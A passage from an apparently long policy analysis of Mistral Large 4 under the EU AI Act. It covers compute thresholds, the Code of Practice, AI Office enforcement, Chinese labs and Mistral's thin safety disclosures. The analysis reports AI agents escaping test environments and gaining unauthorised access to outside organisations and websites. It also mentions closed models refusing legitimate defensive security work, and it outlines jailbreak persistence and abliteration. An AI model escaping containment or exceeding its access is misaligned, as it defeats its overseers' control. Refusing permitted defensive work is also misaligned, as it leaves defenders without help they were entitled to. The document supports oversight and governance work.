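The hardware gives a second estimate. Mistral trained the model over roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral puts the number of chips at 3,800. Each can do about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training. Running flat out for 60 days, they would have performed

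3,800 × (60 × 86,400) × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Mistral would have crossed the threshold by using a fifth of that capacity. Large training runs often use 30 to 40%, which would put the model at 1.5 to 2 times the threshold. But this would imply training on 50 trillion tokens or more, over three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Mistral may have spent part of the two months on trial runs, or on reinforcement learning, which tends to use chips less efficiently.

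Mistral did three more weeks of reinforcement learning before releasing the weights. The computing used for this also counts, because the Act adds up all the computing meant to improve a model before release. Mistral Large 4 is more likely than not above the threshold, but an outsider can't be sure.

Mistral knows the exact figure and had to notify the Commission if the model is above the threshold. Neither the company nor the Commission appears to have announced a notification or a designation. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would show whether this model is one of them, but no such list seems to be public.

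### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act gives little detail on how a provider should assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission therefore published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Mistral signed all three chapters. The Commission lists only one partial signatory, xAI, which signed just the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign.

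The safety chapter applies to signatories whose models have systemic risk. It has four main parts, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through measure by measure:

- **A framework.** The company sets measurable risk tiers in advance, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and estimates when they will pass the highest tier they are in. It leaves safety margins for dangers that its tests might miss.
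- **A model report.** Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks, its test results and why the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Outside evaluation.** The company gives enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, and promises not to retaliate against good-faith research.
- **Incident reporting.** The company reports serious incidents to the regulator by fixed deadlines, such as two days for one that affects critical infrastructure.

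This is close to what Mistral promised in Seoul, except that a regulator now receives the documents. The company still chooses how much risk to accept, but it must choose beforehand. CSET considers this critical because the company then can't raise its tolerance when a release date approaches. The Code also allows development and release to proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable. DeepSeek's policy lists nearly the same four risks but mostly leaves out decisions about whether to proceed.

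The framework must also name who is responsible for overseeing risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is being done. A study published by the European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), includes a detailed checklist for assigning these roles. These assignments would show the AI Office who inside the company is supposed to act on a bad result, which no test of a released model can show.

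A trailing lab can avoid some of these duties. A company does not have to give outside evaluators access or publish summaries if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable comparison model. As with DeepSeek's tiers, a company's duties then depend partly on what its competitors have released. The exception makes sense for a weaker model with comparable protections. Mistral should find it harder to use the exception in cybersecurity, because it advertises Large 4 as doing work that leading closed models refuse.

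### What the Commission can enforce

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the AI Office can use in sequence. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information, including model reports. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

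The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the same 3% maximum to those cases.

Models released since 2 August 2025 had to comply with the Act from release, but the Commission had no power to enforce this until 2 August 2026 and could only ask providers to cooperate. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek's original R1, but not to V4 Pro, Kimi K3 or Mistral Large 4.

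Most supervision is supposed to be informal. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool and says it will use its formal powers where these are not enough. Talking first is reasonable, since a company may explain its testing more freely to a regulator that isn't preparing a fine. But the AI Office has little choice. Christoph reports that the unit overseeing systemic-risk models is small, that few independent evaluators are qualified to help it, and that one study recommended at least 160 staff for such supervision by 2030. If the office can't read every model report closely, it will probably concentrate on the American frontier companies, and Mistral would then get less scrutiny because it trails them.

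### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU. Probably fewer had to explain their safety practice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links the figure of more than 30 to questions about copyright, and reports separately that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions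 about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

These questions concern a company's conduct, which neither CAISI nor Concordia could observe by testing DeepSeek's models. The Commission hasn't said which companies received them. Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Not receiving a request wouldn't mean much, because Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers with which it was already in close contact.

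On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also threatened that it could recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He was responding to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got out of control. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that the requests so far are a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The Commission has not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a corrective measure for any developer of general-purpose models.

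In the same incidents, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, as Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reports.

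The Act's duties apply to models placed on the European market, which may not include a model still in testing. If the Act is read to exclude such models, it would not have covered the escape of MiniMax's M4 from its test environment, even if MiniMax later sold the model in Europe. The Code, however, asks signatories to assess risks during development, so Mistral might face a stricter standard than a Chinese company that never signed.

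### Applying the Act to a Chinese company

A company places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, whether or not it charges. An API or a chatbot for Europeans counts, and so do weights that Europeans can download from a public site. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot therefore have the same basic duties as Mistral, and the same additional duties if they train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They also need a representative in the EU unless the open-source exemption applies. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for AI providers, says the AI Office now expects companies to have appointed one.

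No Chinese developer was on the list of Code signatories that the Commission published in August 2025, and none is known to have signed since. Chinese developers can comply with the Act in other ways, but the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that haven't signed should expect more requests and have to provide more detail. DeepSeek could use its new risk policy as part of its answer to such a request. Some of the August requests went to companies in Asia, but the Commission didn't name them, so they may have been Japanese or Korean rather than Chinese.

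Unlike American chip controls, the Act gives a lab an incentive to improve its safety practice. The strength of that incentive depends on how much the European market is worth to the lab. Alibaba has a good deal to lose, since it sells cloud services in Europe and owns the shopping site AliExpress, and a fine of 3% of the group's revenue would come to more than €3 billion. It has also yielded to the Commission before. In June 2025, after an investigation into illegal products on its site, AliExpress gave legally binding commitments under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AI Act allows the same kind of settlement.

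DeepSeek has much less in Europe for the Commission to seize. The Commission could fine it, but Chinese courts would have no duty to collect the money. The EU and its member states can, however, make the hosted service harder to get. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download R1's weights.

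The Act is hardest to enforce once a model's weights have been released. Under Article 93, the Commission could order a Chinese lab to withdraw a model, and the lab might remove the files from Hugging Face. The order would not bind Hugging Face, so if the lab refused, removal would depend on the platform acting voluntarily or under another law. Either way, existing copies would stay in circulation. Copies of Mistral Large 4 would also remain after a recall, even though Mistral would presumably obey the order. The Act can therefore affect what an open-weight developer does before a release far more than what happens after it.

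European businesses that use Chinese models may be a better source of influence. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release and a European company builds a product on the model anyway, that company takes on the provider's duties. A bank's lawyers would rather choose a supplier that has already done a systemic-risk assessment than write one for somebody else's model, which gives Chinese labs a commercial reason to do the work. CSET adds that companies are unlikely to train separate large models for different jurisdictions, so testing done for Europe would benefit users elsewhere too. This could fail if a lab gives up its European business customers, or if few of them ask for the assessment.

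The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and another for businesses that build on their models. The office could use the first to learn things about a Chinese lab that the company would not disclose. But Chinese officials have discussed treating leaks of model technology as a national security offence, so an engineer in Hangzhou would take a far greater risk by using it than one in Paris.

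### What the public gets to see

A Code signatory must send the AI Office its complete, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, but may not have to publish any of it. CSET notes that companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny of the companies.

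The Future of Life Institute found no safety framework at Mistral in June 2026, and its reviewers gave the company an F in that domain. Perhaps Mistral didn't need a framework because none of its models covered by the rules had passed the threshold by then. Or perhaps it had given the AI Office a detailed framework that nobody else could read. These would be very different safety practices, but the reviewers couldn't have told them apart. If Mistral Large 4 is above the threshold, the AI Office should have had both a framework and a model report before the release.

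There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. A model report may describe how to get around a safeguard or which biology questions a model answers too well, and companies will tell a regulator more if competitors can't read it. But those reasons hardly justify hiding whether Mistral has a framework or which result would stop a release, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish the same information about themselves.

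Providers have also been slow to publish the summary of training content, the one document that all of them must make public. Euractiv reported in August that many companies had published only superficial information or none. The European Open Source AI Index lists nothing on the training data of Mistral Large 3, which came out after the requirement took effect. That entry is not wholly reliable, since its documentation link leads to a MiniMax model, but it is consistent with Mistral's low score in Stanford's transparency index.

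Even the AI Office may see less than the rules suggest. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code lets providers decide what is relevant enough to disclose. For example, a company that stops testing after a week has judged that it has enough evidence, but its report may present this as a technical detail. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of where such judgements arise, so that each company has to explain its choice and others can compare the choices. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs.

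A public list would help most with companies like Mistral, which disclose little voluntarily. Europeans can currently learn more about OpenAI's precautions from the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires than about Mistral's from anything disclosed under European law.

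## Mistral's own safety practice and Mistral Large 4

The AI Act makes little information public, so outsiders who want to know how Mistral handles dangerous capabilities depend mostly on what the company chooses to publish. This consists of short model cards, a list of prohibited uses, many capability scores and, since October 2026, one figure for how often its newest model refuses to help with cyberattacks.

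### What Mistral publishes

Mistral leaves most of the responsibility for safety to whoever runs the model. *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, an outside analysis by ConductAtlas of one of the company's cards, notes that Mistral lets deployers judge whether their own safety controls are adequate and sets no minimum. Mistral also prohibits some uses, including weapons development and disinformation, but ConductAtlas points out that with open weights, enforcement depends on the deployer's controls. Relying on deployers works when they mean well, but someone who downloads the model to attack a hospital is also a deployer and has no reason to add controls that would prevent the attack.

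Older documentation contains even less detail. In *Mistral Large 24.11*, Microsoft's Azure catalogue entry for a model from November 2024, the fields for safety techniques, safety evaluations, known limitations and acceptable use are all marked as not supplied by the provider. Mistral may have published some of this information elsewhere, but a business choosing a model from the catalogue would not have seen it there.

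The older models have mixed results on outside benchmarks. MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* rates a model from February 2024 "Very Good", the second-highest of five grades. The bar for that grade is fairly low, since a model can apparently earn it in the indiscriminate weapons category while giving unsafe answers to up to 12% of the prompts.

Mistral Large 3, the model in the AI Safety Index, came last on all four of the index's benchmarks, but its result on one of them, HELM Safety, is partly an artefact. HELM Safety averages five tests, including one for social bias on which Large 3 scored 0.14. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.33, and the model probably failed to answer in the required format. Google's Gemini scored 0.00 on the same test, but its published average of 0.87 is correct only if that test is excluded. If the test were excluded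 for every model, Mistral's average would rise from 0.67 to about 0.80, and it would overtake Z.ai.

The other results are harder to excuse. According to the Future of Life Institute, Large 3 scored 0.47 on a jailbreak resistance test, the lowest of any model in the index. It properly refused only 21% of requests in the AIR-Bench category that includes cybersecurity, while the next-worst model, DeepSeek's, refused 70%. It also appears to have refused none of the hazardous questions in a virology test, though DeepSeek V4 Pro did no better.

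Mistral does not appear to have published a safety framework since the institute looked for one in June. But it had outsiders attack Mistral Large 4 before releasing the weights, and it signed a new international declaration in November.

### Three weeks between the preview and the weights

On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 through its API and promised the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would attack a version of the model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Reducing moderation for these tests is good practice, because testers who face a company's filters learn mainly about the filters, which people who download the weights won't have. Mistral was also right to schedule the testing before releasing the weights, whereas Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro almost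 certainly came after that model's release.

But before anyone could know what the testers would find, Mistral had announced roughly when it would release the weights. It also kept training the model during the testing. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. A change that large could also affect what the model can do for an attacker. The Future of Life Institute records whether companies release the version they last tested for safety. Google, for example, disclosed the changes it made to Gemini after testing. Mistral hasn't made clear whether the red-teamers ever saw the version it released on 29 October.

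| | Preview, 6 October | Weights, 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's claims about capability | Among the world's top five models on a cybersecurity index; solves 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises | Best open-weight model for coding; 51% on the same cybersecurity index |
| Safety evidence | Red-teaming announced, without results | 96.6% of malicious cyber requests refused, by Mistral's own measurement |

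Mistral does not appear to have published what the red-teamers found, or any result for Large 4 on biology, chemistry, manipulation or loss of control. The technical report, which was still unpublished in late October, could include some of this.

Several outside companies have tested Mistral Large 4's capabilities, but nobody appears to have published an independent assessment of its safety. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, ran it on coding and cybersecurity tasks. The data company Surge had people compare its code with code from rival models. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested how well it finds flaws in source code and gave Mistral a favourable quotation.

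The Chinese models have had more published outside testing than Mistral's. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have all been tested for dangerous capabilities or safeguards, largely because the American government worries about China. Washington worries less about a French model, and coming from an allied country seems to have meant less scrutiny for Large 4. Access is no obstacle, since Stanciuc reports that a compressed version of Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, which a university or a national testing institute could rent.

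### What the refusal rate is worth

Mistral measured refusals on the cybersecurity prompts in three public collections of harmful requests: JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. It published the following averages:

| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 84% |
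| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with Large 3's 21%, but Mistral has probably improved a good deal. The company also seems to have raised the refusal rate slightly during the three weeks in which the model got much better at coding.

However, a model with a high refusal rate can still help attackers. Kimi K3 refuses 94% of these requests, only three points fewer than Large 4, yet the British and American governments found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks they set it. A model can refuse a bluntly worded request for malware and still work through a 32-step intrusion when the instructions present it as a task to complete. Large 4 could therefore be very useful to a patient attacker despite its high refusal rate.

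Even a 96.6% refusal rate leaves room for persistence. If someone rephrases a request twenty times, and each attempt independently has a 3.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.966<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.50

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests however a user words them. But attackers also learn from each refusal, as Concordia did in its adaptive jailbreaks of V4 Pro. Mistral doesn't say whether it tried similar attacks.

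Mistral says the model distinguishes defensive work from attacks and handles defensive work without needless refusals. This is hard to do from text alone, because reproducing a software flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. The model often has only the user's account of the purpose, and an attacker can claim to be testing their own company's network. Retraining can also remove refusals, so the refusal rate mostly measures how the model responds to people who haven't retrained it.

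### Mensch's case

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, thinks the companies that talk most about safety have been careless with their own systems. He told CNBC on 29 September that the American debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He said that agents with many tools can act unexpectedly, so companies need systems to contain them, and that Mistral gives its business customers monitoring for this purpose. CNBC also reported that Mistral has no plans to slow the development of its advanced models.

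Recent events supported his argument. That month an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website without permission, and in July Anthropic had reported the three break-ins by its Claude models. Both companies have long safety frameworks, which did not prevent these incidents. If a company loses control of its agents and then asks the whole industry to slow down, a competitor can reasonably ask why everyone should slow down because of that company's failure.

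But "cover" doesn't fit everything that happened. The day before the interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards, an expensive decision to make merely for appearances. Outsiders know about the three Claude cases because Anthropic disclosed them. They have no comparable account of Mistral's internal testing, so the lack of reported incidents there could mean better containment, less capable agents or less disclosure.

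Mensch has been sceptical of extreme risk for years. In 2024 he told The New York Times that talk of artificial general intelligence was "about creating God", and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. During the 2023 negotiations over the AI Act, he argued that the law should regulate products, not the models underneath them. He reasoned that companies responsible for a safe product would demand controllable models, and that suppliers would compete to provide them. The Future of Life Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and at times dismiss it. Mensch's remarks about agents are more measured. He accepts that models can behave in ways their users did not intend, but he sees this as a problem for each company that deploys an agent, not as a reason to restrict the model.

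Mistral's argument for open weights follows from the same view. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, says customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for business continuity (Nolan, 2026). They had reason to worry, since Washington's June order had cut off two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks. Nobody can cut off a model that a company already holds on its own servers. Stock adds that closed models can refuse legitimate defensive work. After the July breach at Hugging Face, its staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai.

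The Hugging Face case is a strong argument for giving defenders access to capable open models, but it is less clear that they needed another one, since the Z.ai model was already available. A company can also serve defenders without publishing weights. Mistral did so in October, when it gave vetted partners a version with fewer restrictions, although such partners would still depend on Mistral to keep the service running.

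The harder objection is that customer control protects only the customer. A bank that runs Large 4 can limit what its own agents do and watch for accidents, but it can't control what a criminal does with another copy. Product regulation doesn't cover the criminal either, because he isn't selling a product. Mistral's monitoring helps its business customers, but people who download the model don't have to use it.

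### Is Mistral too far behind to need scrutiny?

Mistral Large 4 trails the frontier in general ability. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and people in Surge's blind comparison preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78% of cases. Someone could cite this lag to defend Mistral's thin disclosures, arguing that stronger models had already made possible whatever Mistral's models make possible.

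In cybersecurity, however, Mistral's preview announcement claimed that Large 4 had the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then patching it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral presents this as an advantage for defenders, which it is. But how much a model helps an ordinary attacker depends on whether it complies as well as how capable it is, so on tasks like this one Large 4 may help an attacker more than a more capable model that refuses.

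A better version of the defence compares Large 4 with other open models, which an attacker could download instead. Stock called Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding", but Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows it third among open models. It scored 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. On the narrower test of finding, reproducing and patching flaws, the released version scored 79%, level with MiMo and three points ahead of DeepSeek's model.

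Under DeepSeek's risk policy, Large 4's index score would make it L1 for cyberattacks, which requires only an ordinary assessment. On the narrower test it equals the best open model, which would make it L2 and subject to much stricter conditions. Mistral has published no conditions for either case. It can fairly argue that Large 4 adds little to what attackers already have, but only if it gives up the claim that Large 4 is the best open model for this work.

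The defence is also temporary, by Mensch's own account. He told CNBC that the American lead is "not extremely large" and that he expects Mistral's next generation of models to close the gap "very significantly". If he is right, Mistral needs tests and release conditions in place before it trains those models, and these take time to set up.

### The Paris Call

Mistral backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, eleven days after the release of Large 4's weights. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead counts six countries and ten companies, among them Japan's Sakana AI. No Chinese developer appears on either list, and China, the United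 States, Google and Meta did not sign.

The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support evaluation by qualified independent testers where appropriate, and to build ways to shut models down during training and internal use as well as after release. Governments, researchers and developers agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to work towards common methods for testing dangerous capabilities.

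Acting on this would be a substantial change for Mistral. But each promise has a loophole. Support for outside evaluation is to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which requires little of a company that has published no such evaluation. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so it excludes every downloaded copy of Large 4. On abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, developers only acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open weights.

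CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration has little force. It sets no shared limits on risk and, unlike the Seoul pledge, doesn't ask companies to set their own. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline, so its signature on a vaguer text with no deadline is little reason to expect better. The promise about known risks can at least be checked. Mistral has had outsiders attack Large 4, and it could publish a summary of what they found without revealing how to repeat the attacks.

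### Who else could press Mistral

Apart from the AI Office, the French state has the most ways to influence Mistral. It buys the company's products, holds a stake through the public investment bank Bpifrance and has had an AI evaluation institute, INESIA, since 2025. French officials may well be among the "state authorities" that tested Large 4, though Mistral didn't name them. If so, part of the French government knows more about the model's dangers than the public does.

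It is less certain that the French government would use its influence. In 2023 France, with Germany and Italy, resisted binding rules in the AI Act for the models underlying AI products. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and lobbying on the subject at the time. Macron has since urged the French to use Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The wish for technological independence has grown. On 3 December 2026, eight European groups agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

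Seeking independence weakens the French state's bargaining position as well as its will to bargain. A buyer can influence a supplier if it is ready to buy from someone else, but France has almost no alternative to Mistral if it insists on a European model of this size. Mistral can therefore expect the contract whether or not it improves its safety practice. American chip controls have the same weakness as a way of influencing Chinese labs.

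The military is in the same position but wants different things. The armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute describes the company as building defence applications around European sovereignty while disclaiming responsibility for how customers deploy them. An army cares a great deal about whether a model is reliable, leaks secrets or could be hijacked by an enemy. It has much less interest in a model that refuses to help with attacks. Military customers could therefore make Mistral more careful about security but less inclined to restrict dangerous capabilities.

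Commercial customers push Mistral in a similar direction. Those who asked for business continuity want a model that nobody can take away, and according to Stanciuc some already use Large 4 to look for vulnerabilities in their own applications. Banks and hospitals are regulated and could demand test results before buying, but they would mostly ask about risks to themselves. A bank has little reason to pay for a study of whether the model helps strangers make a virus, unless the law requires one before purchase.

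Investors have leverage while Mistral needs money to train larger models, and Mensch told CNBC that the company has been raising capital for that purpose. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, was Mistral's largest shareholder after the September 2025 funding round. Both companies had signed an open letter that July asking the EU to delay parts of the AI Act by two years, so ASML seems unlikely to demand more than the law requires. A serious accident or a large fine could lead any investor to demand more.

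Dependence on Mistral could also be a reason to examine the company more closely. Stock warns customers that a developer could tweak a Chinese model to send out a company's secrets, while Mistral advertises its own model's "clear lineage". Buyers can't confirm the lineage of either Mistral's or DeepSeek's models from the weights. A government that plans to run ministries, hospitals and parts of its army on one company's models has a strong interest in seeing the training records and red-teaming results, and could require both in its next contract.
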